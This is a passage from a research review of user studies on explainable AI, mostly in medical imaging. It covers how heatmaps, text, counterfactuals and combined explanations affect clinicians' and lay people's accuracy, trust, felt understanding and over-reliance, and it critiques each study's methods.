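| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) by 6.1 points (p < .0001). Adding the explanation raised it by only another 0.9 points, which was not significant (p = .34). But compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18 percent (both p < .0001). Trust also rose in 24 of the 33 assessments counted by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*.

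The clinicians became more confident but not measurably more accurate. They also agreed with the AI more often overall (p = .009). Agreement with wrong advice rose by 4.8 points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so the study does not confirm or rule out a serious increase in over-reliance.

Even the 6.1-point gain from seeing the AI's diagnosis is weak evidence of understanding. The system had a balanced accuracy of 81 percent on its test images, well above what the clinicians achieved with its help, so they could have improved further by accepting every diagnosis.

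Clinicians' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the AI than on the strength of its evidence. The explanation told them whether the evidence for each feature was strong, yet average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the system was certain and 6.96 when it was not. Over the two rounds with AI, clinicians rated their trust at 7.55 when they shared the AI's diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. When the clinician and the AI had both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if the AI named the same features the clinician had chosen in the first round (correlation 0.23). This suggests that people trust explanations that resemble their own reasoning, a quality closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

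The order of the rounds complicates all these comparisons. Most participants saw the same photographs three times, while seven who joined from a pilot study saw them only in the last two rounds. The explanation always came last, so some of the added confidence may have come from familiarity. No round used only the text or only the outlines, so Chanda and colleagues attribute the effects to the combination as a whole, and nobody can calculate the gain from combining the two.

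### Eye movements as a measure of effort

Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison with a later version of the system and recorded where people looked. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 photographs, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanation as well. Webcams tracked the eyes of about two thirds of them, and the rest wore dedicated eye trackers.

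This time, the explanation significantly improved balanced accuracy, from 79.9 to 82.7 percent (p = .013). Chanda and colleagues offer several possible reasons. They showed only the explanation in which the system was most confident, used a better classifier, and no longer asked participants to rate their trust and confidence. The first reason would support shorter explanations, but the study did not test it separately. The two results may not conflict, because the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points differ by 1.9, which is within the margin of error of about 2.8.

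Results from the 25 dermatologists in the group with the dedicated eye tracker hint at where the improvement came from, although this group's own gain was not significant. Together they made 400 diagnoses in each round. With the explanation, the number that matched the AI's rose from 342 to 355, and the number that were correct rose from about 336 to 345. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, the dermatologists must have accepted correct advice about 11 more times and wrong advice about 2 more times. They did better mainly by following the AI more often, which helps when the AI is accurate.

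The researchers measured cognitive load by counting fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point. More fixations may mean that someone is uncertain or cannot find what they are looking for.

| Average fixations per photograph | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked around more when they disagreed with the AI, in both rounds (p < .001). A difficult photograph can lead to both, so disagreement may not have caused the extra effort. With explanations, they looked around about a sixth more, even though they had seen the photographs before. Some increase is unavoidable when the screen has more on it, so the figures cannot separate useful reading from overload. Testing text or outlines alone would help show whether adding the second format is worth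 the extra effort.

To measure difficulty, Chanda and colleagues calculated how much the dermatologists disagreed among themselves about each photograph, using entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of dermatologists who chose diagnosis i. H is zero if they all agree and highest if they split evenly. With the diagnosis alone, harder photographs drew slightly more fixations (correlation 0.14). With explanations, the correlation was 0.01 for the webcam and eye-tracker groups combined, but 0.13 in each group when the researchers analysed them separately. The near-zero figure may therefore come from pooling two devices that recorded very different numbers of fixations, rather than from explanations removing the extra effort of hard cases.

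More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. The correlation between experience and number of fixations was −0.44 when they saw the diagnosis alone and −0.31 when they also saw the explanation. The effect of explanations on accuracy did not vary with experience. In the earlier melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of the type of image used had gained slightly more from explanations. Neither result supports the expertise reversal prediction that experts do better with less explanation. Knowing the vocabulary may help people use explanations that consist of technical features.

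Marking regions of an image can also reduce effort when it shortens a search. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had six ophthalmologists examine photographs of the retina for early damage from diabetes, which can consist of tiny spots. The ophthalmologists worked without AI, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus up to 12 boxes drawn on the image. The network scores many small patches separately and averages the scores to get its output, so the boxes show the patches that contributed most. The researchers report that accuracy for mild disease improved by 17.5 percent and screening time by about 25 percent. Three of the six ophthalmologists were co-authors of the paper. The study had no written explanations, so it supports marking regions but not combining the marks with text.

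### Three explanations of a patient's risk

Clinicians also use AI that works with measurements instead of images. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) studied a neural network that uses 55 kinds of information, including heart rate and blood tests, to estimate whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each of the 39 nurses and physicians in the study saw explanations for five realistic patients whom the network had placed at high risk.

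The feature attribution listed the measurements that raised the risk score most. The counterfactual replaced three to five kinds of measurement with values from other patients, such as a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure, until the risk fell below the top 5 percent. The rule gave conditions under which the patient would almost certainly stay in the top 5 percent, whatever the other measurements were. One rule combined raised blood lactate with extra oxygen, fast breathing and a heart rate above 92.

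Participants rated on a scale from −2 to +2 whether each explanation had increased their understanding of how the model makes predictions. Attributions averaged 0.74, counterfactuals 0.55 and rules 0.52, and attributions scored significantly higher after adjustment for other factors. When participants rated the three types in general at the end, the differences were not significant. These are self-ratings, and participants did not have to predict what the model would do.

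The attributions may also have scored higher because they showed more measurements: the five most important, plus any that appeared in the other two explanations. A comparison using the same measurements in all three types would show whether the form of the explanation mattered.

Brown and colleagues showed participants the three types of explanation one at a time, in random order, and collected ratings after each. They did not compare a combined explanation with single ones, but by the third explanation participants had seen all three for the same patient, which amounts to a combination in sequence. After each explanation, participants could change their ranking of the five measurements that mattered most for the patient's risk, and they made fewer changes after later explanations. The later explanations may have repeated what participants already knew, or participants may have already made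 up their minds.

At the end, 18 of the 39 participants, fewer than half, said they wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 7 of those wanted all three. Brown and colleagues nonetheless conclude that clinicians generally prefer multiple explanations. Most participants also wanted short versions of the attributions and rules, which is hard to reconcile with showing everything at once. The study cannot show how any of these explanations affects over-reliance, because all five patients were meant to look high-risk and the model rated them that way.

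### Text from newer language models

The decoder in the chest X-ray study wrote short texts in the style of radiology reports. Newer vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can write longer explanations and answer questions. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models, found that physicians diagnosed more accurately with them than without them. That comparison measures the value of the whole system, including its advice, so it is weak evidence about its explanations. The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) mentions both a benefit and the risk that the chest X-ray study found with text.

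Fluent text may also have little to do with the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports a test with 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding the models were asked about. A control model that received only text answered "yes" to 176 of the 200 questions. LLaVA-Med-7B, which received the images, answered 197 questions and said "yes" every time. Its answers were therefore correct only for patients who had the finding. All the systems tested were less accurate than the radiologists they were compared with.

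Such a model could produce a sentence that agrees with a heatmap but produce the same sentence for a clear lung. Developers can check for this by asking the model the same question about a different patient's X-ray and seeing whether the text changes. A reader study that pairs newer text with marked regions would need this check as well as the four conditions of the chest X-ray study. Otherwise, doctors might reject a useful heatmap because of a sentence that did not depend on the image, or accept a wrong diagnosis because the sentence happened to fit.

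## Ratings of understanding, satisfaction and trust

Vision-language models can also write text to accompany an explanation a system already displays, such as a heatmap or a chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked whether such text makes people feel they understand and trust the system more. The study collected ratings and did not test participants' actual understanding.

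### Adding text to charts and heatmaps

In August 2026, 128 people recruited online looked at explanations from seven AI systems. One system predicted a person's occupation from a biography, and another checked circuit boards for defects. The explanations included highlighted words, a heatmap and several kinds of chart. Participants found the beeswarm plot hardest. It has a row for each feature and a dot for each case. A dot's position shows how far the feature pushed the output up or down, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low.

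Every participant saw all seven explanations twice, once alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the participants began with the round without text. The language model received a picture of each explanation and some background on the system, then described how to read the picture, what it showed in this case and how it could help users. After each explanation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood the system and trusted its prediction.

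| Rating | Without text | With text | Difference | Difference in the first round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 | +0.10 |

Both overall differences were significant (p < .001). The last column compares people who began with text to those who began without it. This comparison is useful because people who have seen both versions can guess what the researchers are looking for. The gain in understanding was still significant in this first-round comparison (p = .004), but the gain in trust was not (p = .40). The first-round comparison is much less precise than the overall one, so text may still have increased trust.

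Responses varied widely around the average. About 56 percent of participants felt they understood more with text, 19 percent reported no change and 26 percent felt they understood less. The median gain was 0.14 points, equivalent to rating one of the seven explanations one step higher.

People who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained most. This fits learning research, which predicts that novices need more help. However, frequent users started with higher ratings, so they had less room to improve on a five-point scale. Truss and colleagues also say the less experienced participants may have become overconfident.

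Many participants are unlikely to have read the full text. The circuit board text has about 200 words and takes roughly 50 seconds to read, but half of the participants left that page within 15 seconds, including the time they needed to enter their ratings. Ratings of understanding still rose by 0.53 points for the circuit board, more than for any other system. Skimming may have been enough, since readers can learn from a single sentence that yellow marks the important regions. Participants may also have felt better informed just because there was a text.

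An earlier round of the study, with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, makes the role of reading even less clear. The text added about 20 seconds to the median time per page in that round, compared with just over one second in the main study. The gain in understanding was 0.43 points, not clearly different from the main study's 0.35.

The texts also contained material that could raise ratings without helping anyone read a chart. The circuit-board text, for example, mentioned that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. Three of the seven texts included performance information. Without those three, the gains were still 0.33 for understanding and 0.22 for trust.

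No group received the text without the picture, so we can't calculate from this study the gain from combining the two. The text described the picture in words, so it might have received the same ratings alone.

### What the mediation analysis shows

Truss and colleagues also wanted to know whether people trusted the systems more because they felt they understood them. They used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable, here understanding, and a remainder. For each participant, they calculated how much the average rating of understanding changed with text (ΔU) and how much the average rating of trust changed (ΔT). They then fitted a line through the 128 pairs of values:

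ΔT = c′ + b · ΔU

The slope b is how much more trust went with each extra point of understanding. The constant c′ is the expected change in trust for someone whose understanding did not change. The full model also adjusts for each person's general level of understanding, but this adjustment made almost no difference.

The average change in understanding, called a, was 0.351, and b was 0.682. The total change in trust, c, then splits as follows:

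c = a · b + c′ = 0.239 + 0.016 = 0.255

The first part is the indirect effect. The researchers resampled the participants 10,000 times and obtained a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.115 to 0.380 for this effect. The remaining 0.016 was not significantly different from zero. Almost all of the increase in trust was therefore associated with an increase in felt understanding.

This does not show that understanding caused the gain in trust. Suppose half of the participants like the fluent text and add one point to both ratings, while the other half change nothing. The slope is then 1 and the remainder is 0, so the analysis attributes the whole gain in trust to understanding. But both ratings rose because people liked the text, and neither rating influenced the other. The figures would also look the same if people first came to trust the system and then concluded that they must have understood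 it.

The experiment varied whether people saw text, not how much they understood, so it can't show whether understanding led to trust or the reverse. To find out, researchers would have to change understanding separately, for instance by teaching some participants to read beeswarm plots, and then measure whether trust changed.

Even if participants' trust came from a feeling of understanding, that feeling could be mistaken. An objective test of their mental models (their internal pictures of how the system works) could have asked whether a higher value of some feature raises a product's predicted quality, or what the system would report for a new case. Without such a test, a text that teaches people something can produce the same results as one that only sounds convincing. Truss and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and recommend comprehension checks and tests of whether people notice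 errors.

Such checks are more important because the language model worked from the picture and background information, and did not examine the system that had made the prediction. If the heatmap misrepresented that system, the language model's description would have been clear but wrong.

### Doctors' ratings of pairs and single formats

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed doctors about single formats as well as pairs. The doctors rated a heatmap, a bounding box (a rectangle drawn around the suspected disease), a written report and a conversation with a chatbot. They also rated four pairs, each combining one visual and one written format, and a diagnosis without any explanation.

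The 33 respondents were described as physicians, but about five were medical students. The others were roughly 16 assistant physicians, eight specialists and four senior physicians. Only about four respondents worked in radiology, and 63 percent said they had no real experience with AI-based diagnosis.

The box with the report received the highest ratings on all four scales, which ran from 1 to 5. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

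| Rating | No explanation | Box | Report | Box and report | Combination gain | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.24 | 3.67 | 3.70 | 4.18 | +0.48 | +0.05 |
| Complete | 1.85 | 2.91 | 3.24 | 3.91 | +0.67 | −0.39 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.64 | 3.36 | 3.06 | 3.82 | +0.46 | +0.04 |
| Usable in practice | 2.64 | 3.55 | 3.36 | 3.88 | +0.33 | −0.39 |

The effects of the two formats on understandability added up. The box alone raised the rating by 0.43 and the report alone by 0.46. Together these gains would give a rating of 4.13, and the actual rating for the pair was 4.18. One would expect this if the box shows where the finding is and the report names it.

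The other pairs did worse than their better part on both scales for which all the averages are available.

| Pair | Gain in completeness | Gain in practical use |
|---|---|---|
| Box and report | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Heatmap and report | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| Box and chatbot | −0.09 | −0.91 |
| Heatmap and chatbot | −0.43 | −0.37 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Only one comparison of two pairs has a published test statistic. Its margin of error is about 0.4 points, and the margins for the others are probably similar. Adding a chatbot to a box lowered ratings by much more than that, which may be because a doctor who can see at a glance where the problem is doesn't want to read a conversation about it.

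The heatmap seems to have weakened the pairs that included it. It scored 2.73 for understandability on its own, below the 3.24 for no explanation. Doctors in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment also liked the heatmap least and the text most, although text alone made them more likely to accept wrong advice. A box also avoids the objection dermatologists raised to coloured heatmaps in the melanoma study.

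Despite the high ratings, many doctors failed to detect the AI's mistakes. Each respondent judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format, and half of the respondents trusted the incorrect ones. With the box and report, 32 percent of the respondents' diagnoses were wrong and another 20 percent were partly wrong. Each format was shown with so few X-rays that one difficult image could have changed its result considerably, so these figures cannot be used to rank the formats.

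Wagner and Schlippe also assembled some of the examples themselves, for example by adding a report to an X-ray from a public collection. The ratings therefore show what doctors would like to receive, but not whether any particular system can produce a box and a report that reflect its own reasoning.

### Ratings rise with complexity only up to a point

Doctors rated the box with the report as more complete than either one alone, but adding detail does not always make an explanation seem clearer. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues had 280 people rate one-sentence explanations of an AI's credit decisions. Some explanations named the features that mattered most, some gave a counterfactual, and some combined the two in the form "even if X were different, but Y were different, the prediction would still be P".

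Participants were randomly assigned to one kind of sentence, and the sentences mentioned between one and three features. About 70 percent found the plain sentences understandable, compared with 75 percent for the counterfactuals and 70 percent for the sentences that joined two explanations. More than half were satisfied with the amount of detail in the joined sentences, compared with only about 40 percent for either of the simpler kinds.

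The number of features had a similar effect. Only about 35 percent of participants thought one feature gave enough detail, compared with 50 percent for two and 60 percent for three. But participants found explanations with two features the easiest to understand. Extra features made plain sentences easier to understand, left counterfactuals about the same and made the joined sentences harder.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that ratings are highest at medium complexity, which here means a sentence with two or three features. The results are preliminary and come from a single task, and a developer cannot use them to judge whether a heatmap with a paragraph of text is already too much. The drop in understandability also comes largely from an awkward type of sentence, which a designer could avoid by writing two short ones.

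### When the diagnosis changes

How much people value an explanation also depends on when they receive it. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), students played patients with stomach trouble who consulted a simulated AI system called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. In the second experiment, MediBot's first diagnosis was a suspected infection from contaminated water. It changed this to irritable bowel syndrome after a negative test. When the patient did not recover, it gave a final diagnosis of coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten.

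The 113 students were divided into four groups. One received no explanation, and another received written reasons for each decision. A third received written reasons with bar charts of how likely each disease was, and a fourth received written reasons with similar past cases. After each week, students rated the explanation on seven-point scales for satisfaction, trust, accuracy, usefulness, completeness and sufficiency.

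Alam and Mueller grouped the weeks into pairs. In weeks 3 and 4, when the first diagnosis had failed and the patient was still ill, both combined explanations scored higher than text alone on satisfaction, sufficiency, completeness and perceived accuracy, but not significantly higher on trust or usefulness. In the first two weeks and the last two, neither combination beat text alone on any scale. Text alone did not score significantly better than no explanation at any stage.

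One reason may be that people look for an explanation when something seems to be going wrong. Once the patient had the right diagnosis, all four groups gave high ratings. Averaging ratings over the whole course of an illness could therefore hide the effect, and collecting them only in the difficult weeks would exaggerate it.

The experiment supports adding charts or cases to text, at least for keeping patients satisfied. But no group saw charts or cases without the text. Since text alone had so little effect, the charts or cases might have received the same ratings without it. No group saw both charts and cases either, so the experiment didn't test combining those two.

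Higher satisfaction was reasonable in this story because MediBot always gave the most likely diagnosis based on what it knew. But the same charts could also reassure patients when a system had overlooked an obvious symptom. Those patients would be just as satisfied, so their ratings would not show that the system had made a mistake.

The first experiment, with 80 students, also shows that an explanation can increase felt understanding without increasing satisfaction. Some students received a tutorial at the start on how MediBot makes diagnoses and why it may need to change them. The tutorial did not make them more satisfied from week to week, but at the end they agreed more strongly than students without explanations that they knew why the diagnosis had changed. A study that measures only satisfaction could miss such an effect.

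### Confidence in a misread explanation

People often think they understand a mechanism more deeply than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to describe how the slider joins the teeth. People who rate their understanding straight after an explanation have not yet had to use what they learned, so their ratings may reflect this illusion.

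Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, investigated what people wrongly read into explanations that are accurate. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning, saw four kinds of explanation of a system that predicts the risk of disease:

- A feature-importance chart ranks the measurements by how much they matter to the system overall.
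- A decision surface is a coloured chart showing how the output for one person changes as two measurements vary.
- A counterfactual is given here as a sentence about one person's measurements.
- The full model is either the equation or the decision tree that the system uses.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the importance chart shows that glucose matters most but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the right answer to a statement about the direction is "impossible to infer". The percentages marked "about" are estimates based on the published regression.

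| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Full model | 50% | about 27% |

Participants rated the decision surface and the importance chart as the easiest to understand. They did best on what these two explanations showed, but were also the most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. For three of the four explanations, they scored below the 33 percent expected from guessing on the open statement.

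Prior knowledge may be part of the reason. Most people have heard that being overweight increases the risk of diabetes, so when a chart lists body mass index as important, they assume that a higher value raises the predicted risk. They may be right about the disease without having learned how this system uses the measurement.

The difference between the explanations may also reflect how people use the answer "cannot infer". Participants chose it fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times. People who avoid it because an explanation looks clear will do better on settled statements and worse on open ones, even if they read the explanation the same way.

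Participants' average confidence in their answers to the open statements was 67 out of 100, although only a little more than a quarter of those answers were correct. On the settled statements, people with the right answer were more confident than people with the wrong one, but on the open statements, those who had misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. This reversal was significant for feature importance and the full model, but not for the other two explanations.

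Xuan and colleagues used simple models whose workings they could check, so all the explanations in this study were faithful and the errors came entirely from the readers. With a neural network, an unfaithful heatmap or sentence could cause further errors that readers find just as convincing.

A second format could reduce this kind of misreading. For example, a sentence next to the importance chart could give the direction of each effect or note that the chart does not show it. Xuan and colleagues suggest both complementary explanations and explicit statements of what an explanation leaves out, but they tested neither. Each participant saw all four kinds of explanation, but each kind was for a different model, so participants could not use one explanation to correct a misreading of another.

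If the second format leaves the same question open, it may only make people surer of their mistake. For example, a fluent description of the importance chart would leave that question open but probably raise ratings of understanding. Hase and Bansal's students also gave the four-part composite good ratings, although it did not clearly improve their predictions.

### What ratings are useful for

Ratings can still help to predict whether people will use a system. Alam and Mueller point out that combined explanations raised satisfaction at the stage when real patients might abandon a diagnostic system, seek a second opinion or ignore its advice. An explanation cannot improve patients' understanding if they have already stopped using the system. But the students could not leave MediBot, so the link between their ratings and what patients do remains an assumption.

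Ratings can also point to confusing designs. Without text, the beeswarm plot and the circuit-board heatmap received the lowest ratings for understanding (3.11 and 3.37), and they improved most when text was added. The seven systems did not differ significantly in improvement, but a developer with time to write only two texts could reasonably choose these two systems. The doctors' ratings also showed that the heatmap was a weak part of a combination, which an average over all the pairs would have hidden.

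A low rating is a reason to investigate a format, but it doesn't prove that the format fails. In Pafla and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the lowest-rated heatmaps scored highest. In Amitai and colleagues' driving study, just over half the participants ranked the combined explanation last, though it helped them most. When this happens, a developer could try a clearer layout or reveal the parts one at a time before removing anything.

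Ratings are more informative when researchers link them to particular answers. Xuan and colleagues could identify misleading explanations because they asked people how confident they were in each judgement. Researchers studying combined explanations could do the same in a forward simulation test and compare how confident people are when their predictions are wrong. They could also ask people to rate their understanding before and after the test. If the rating drops after people try to predict the system's output, the first rating was probably too high.

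## Interviews, observation and explanations given on request

In interviews and think-aloud sessions, people say what they make of an explanation while they use it. Their comments can reveal reasoning that a rating or test score does not show. Zhang and Lim learned from such comments that one participant mistook their coloured bar for rises and falls in tone.

Small samples are good enough for finding such problems. If a share p of users would misread an explanation, the chance that at least one of n participants does so is

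1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A problem that affects 10 percent of people has a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once among 24 participants. But 24 people are too few to measure how common a problem is. If 12 of them misread the explanation, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Comparing groups is harder still, because with ten people per group, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is more than three times the average effect of Mayer's design principles.

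### One flowchart explained in three ways

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 30 people about the AMS algorithm. Austria's public employment agency piloted this system in 2018 but never put it into regular use. It compares a job-seeker's age, gender, education and other attributes with those of a standard group, young men with secondary schooling. Each attribute gets a weight, and the sum s of the weights gives the person's chance of finding work in the short term, in percent:

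chance = 100 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A similar model estimates the long-term chance. Simple rules then place the person in a high, medium or low group, and an employee confirms or corrects the result.

All participants saw the same flowchart of this process, with a fictional job-seeker called Hannah. Ten read written comments on it. Ten heard the examiner explain it and could ask questions throughout. The other ten used a web version with buttons that revealed the text. The added information was meant to be identical, so the study varied the form and kept the content nearly constant, which few of the experiments described so far did. However, every version combined a diagram with words, so the study cannot show whether the combination works better than either part alone.

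Participants then judged several cases and explained in their own words how the algorithm would handle another. Schmude and colleagues coded the answers with a framework from education that lists six facets of understanding: explaining something, interpreting it through personal examples, applying it, taking a critical perspective on it, empathising with others and reflecting on one's own beliefs. Nobody showed all six, but several people combined up to four in one answer.

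In the interviews, people raised concerns that a prediction test would not measure. One man who was looking for work objected that the algorithm uses only numbers and doesn't account for why someone lost a job. His objection identifies something the system leaves out, though it doesn't help anyone predict Hannah's group.

The form of the explanation had only a limited effect on which facets appeared. People who read the text had more trouble understanding it, and one car mechanic said he found it easier when someone explained things and he could ask questions. People in the dialogue group spoke more, and interpreted, empathised and reflected more often.

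Schmude and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the dialogue result: participants spoke more, could ask questions, and had personal contact. When participants talk more, the researchers have more material in which to find a facet. Additional facts are a less likely reason, because participants seldom asked more than four or five short factual questions, mostly about minor details. The groups also differed in makeup, according to the list of participants.

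| | Text | Dialogue | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 33 | 50 | 34 |
| Occupation given as job-seeking | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Worked in employment services | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Job-seekers tended to answer with empathy. The dialogue group might therefore have shown more of it whatever explanation they had received.

The coding also records what kind of statement a person made, not whether it was correct. Schmude and colleagues add that it sometimes failed to separate understanding of the algorithm from understanding of the employment system, and they consider including a quantitative test in future. One of their tasks would suit such a test, because researchers could score the answers against the algorithm's actual weights. Participants had to say why the algorithm classified a female job-seeker with caring duties differently from a male job-seeker without them.

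### Filtering, labelling and editing

The buttons in the web version only revealed more text. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave people more control over explanations of a system that identifies birds. The 24 participants saw three kinds of explanation: a heatmap, a bar chart of how much each part of the bird mattered, and prototypes, which match regions of the photograph to typical image regions. Each kind came in four versions:

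- The static version could not be changed.
- The filtering version had a slider that hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- The overlay version supplied whatever was missing. Pointing at a highlighted region brought up the name of the bird part, and pointing at a name in the bar chart marked the part in the photograph.
- The counterfactual version let people edit the bird through six menus, for example by changing a red wing to blue, and then updated the system's output and the explanation.

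All twelve were mock-ups, which kept their presentation under control but meant that participants were not exploring a working classifier.

Filtering made the explanations less overwhelming for 12 people, and some liked not having to rank the bird parts themselves. Overlays made it easier to connect a patch of the image with a named part. Participants rated overlays significantly better for this than the other three versions, and preferred them overall to the static and counterfactual versions.

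Editing the bird cleared up some confusion but also caused some. The static bar chart had puzzled 16 people, partly because it crossed out the names of parts not visible in the photograph. Six of them worked out what the chart meant by changing the bird and watching the bars. But 12 people found the editing overwhelming, and 11 could not tell which edit had caused which change. Twenty of the 24 found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning, so at least eight found it both useful and overwhelming.

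Six menus with two options each produce 2⁶ = 64 different birds. Participants had about two minutes per explanation, or less than two seconds per bird. In 61 of the 72 trials, they made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next, which requires only seven pictures, including the original.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that designers could enforce this by allowing only one edit at a time. That would make each effect clearer but hide interactions between features. If the system responded to a red wing only when the head was black, a user who turned a white-headed bird's wing red would see no effect and might conclude that wings do not matter.

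Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly across the four versions. After each explanation, they also named the most and least important bird parts, but the published results cover their ratings and comments, not how often these answers were right. Some versions also differed in content, since the filtered heatmap replaced the colour scale with a simple mask. Panigrahi and colleagues call for larger, controlled experiments and warn that people might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe.

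### Five gastroenterologists

Specialists may disagree about whether they want several explanations. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) sent five experienced gastroenterologists a written questionnaire with explanations of a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. The explanations included ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps, separate heatmaps for concepts such as "polyp" and "instrument", and scores for how much each concept mattered across a group of images.

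| Doctor | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grad-CAM heatmap |
| 2 | Chart linking typical cases to concepts |
| 3 | Grad-CAM or concept heatmap, depending on the task |
| 4 | None |
| 5 | Grad-CAM, concept heatmaps and concept scores together |

The third doctor would use Grad-CAM to find an abnormality and a concept heatmap to characterise it. The fourth thought explanations would help scientists more than clinicians. The fifth wanted several kinds of explanation because each offered a different insight into the model. Most of the five favoured showing only one kind, to keep the information simple. The doctors' reasons differed, but five people are too few to show how common each preference is. One of the five wanted a combination, but the true share of doctors who do could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 70 percent.

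The concept scores and concept heatmaps gave conflicting accounts of the network, which is a reason to look at more than one explanation. According to the scores, medical instruments made no significant difference to the output. The heatmaps suggested that instruments made the network more likely to classify an image as normal. To check, Storås and colleagues pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3 to 78.3 percent, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9 to 96.7 percent. A pasted instrument might have covered some of the disease, which could explain the fall but not the rise. The heatmaps therefore seem to have reflected the network's behaviour better than the scores did.

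One of the doctors had considered the scores useful for checking whether the model attends to the right patterns, but here they would have given false reassurance. A doctor who saw both explanations would have noticed that they contradicted each other, but could not have resolved the contradiction during an examination. The researchers needed a new experiment on the network to do that, so this combination was more useful for developing the system than for treating a patient.

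### Letting the user's question set the order

A system can start with a short answer and add more when the user asks, instead of choosing one explanation for everybody. The INTERROLANG chat tool revealed explanations step by step in its prediction test, but in random order. In *Explanation as a process*, Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021) let each question from the user determine the next explanation.

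Their example is a small system that learns which living beings track down which others. From a list of cases, it learned two rules, one of which is

tracks_down(A, B) ← herbivore(A) ∧ plant(B)

The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". A user can ask what "tracks down" means and receive the rules in words. A user who asks why Bobby tracks down a dandelion receives the same rule with the names filled in: because Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. The user can then ask why Bobby is a herbivore and learn that he is a rabbit. The user can keep asking until the program reaches a basic fact, and can then request a picture. Users can also go back a step.

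The program stores the logical proof of its output as a tree and draws each answer from a branch of that tree, so the text is faithful to the system. Finzel and colleagues hope to extend the method to neural networks, which have no such proof. The explanations would then be only as faithful as the rules used to approximate the network.

They built a working demonstration and were still preparing a user study at the time of publication. They also cite an experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw both visual and verbal explanations. This result supports combining pictures with words, but the experiment didn't test whether users learn more when they choose the order.

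Users may also fail to ask the question that would correct their mistake. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues therefore want the designer to choose the second explanation. They argue that free exploration cannot guarantee that users learn what they need, and that a warning about everything an explanation omits would be too long to read.

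Suppose a system predicts a high risk of heart attack, and a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual can correct this by showing that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise together would change the prediction. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think that blood pressure and exercise mattered most, and the attribution corrects that mistake.

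To compare possible pairs, Xuan and colleagues define the information gained by adding explanation Y to explanation X:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in explanation Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with explanation X. If Y contains 10 units and shares 9 with X, it adds only 1 and mostly repeats what the user has already read. If it shares none, it adds all 10, but users may not see how the two explanations fit together. Xuan and colleagues illustrate this second problem with a counterfactual for one person paired with a ranking of features for the whole model. They recommend some overlap, but not much.

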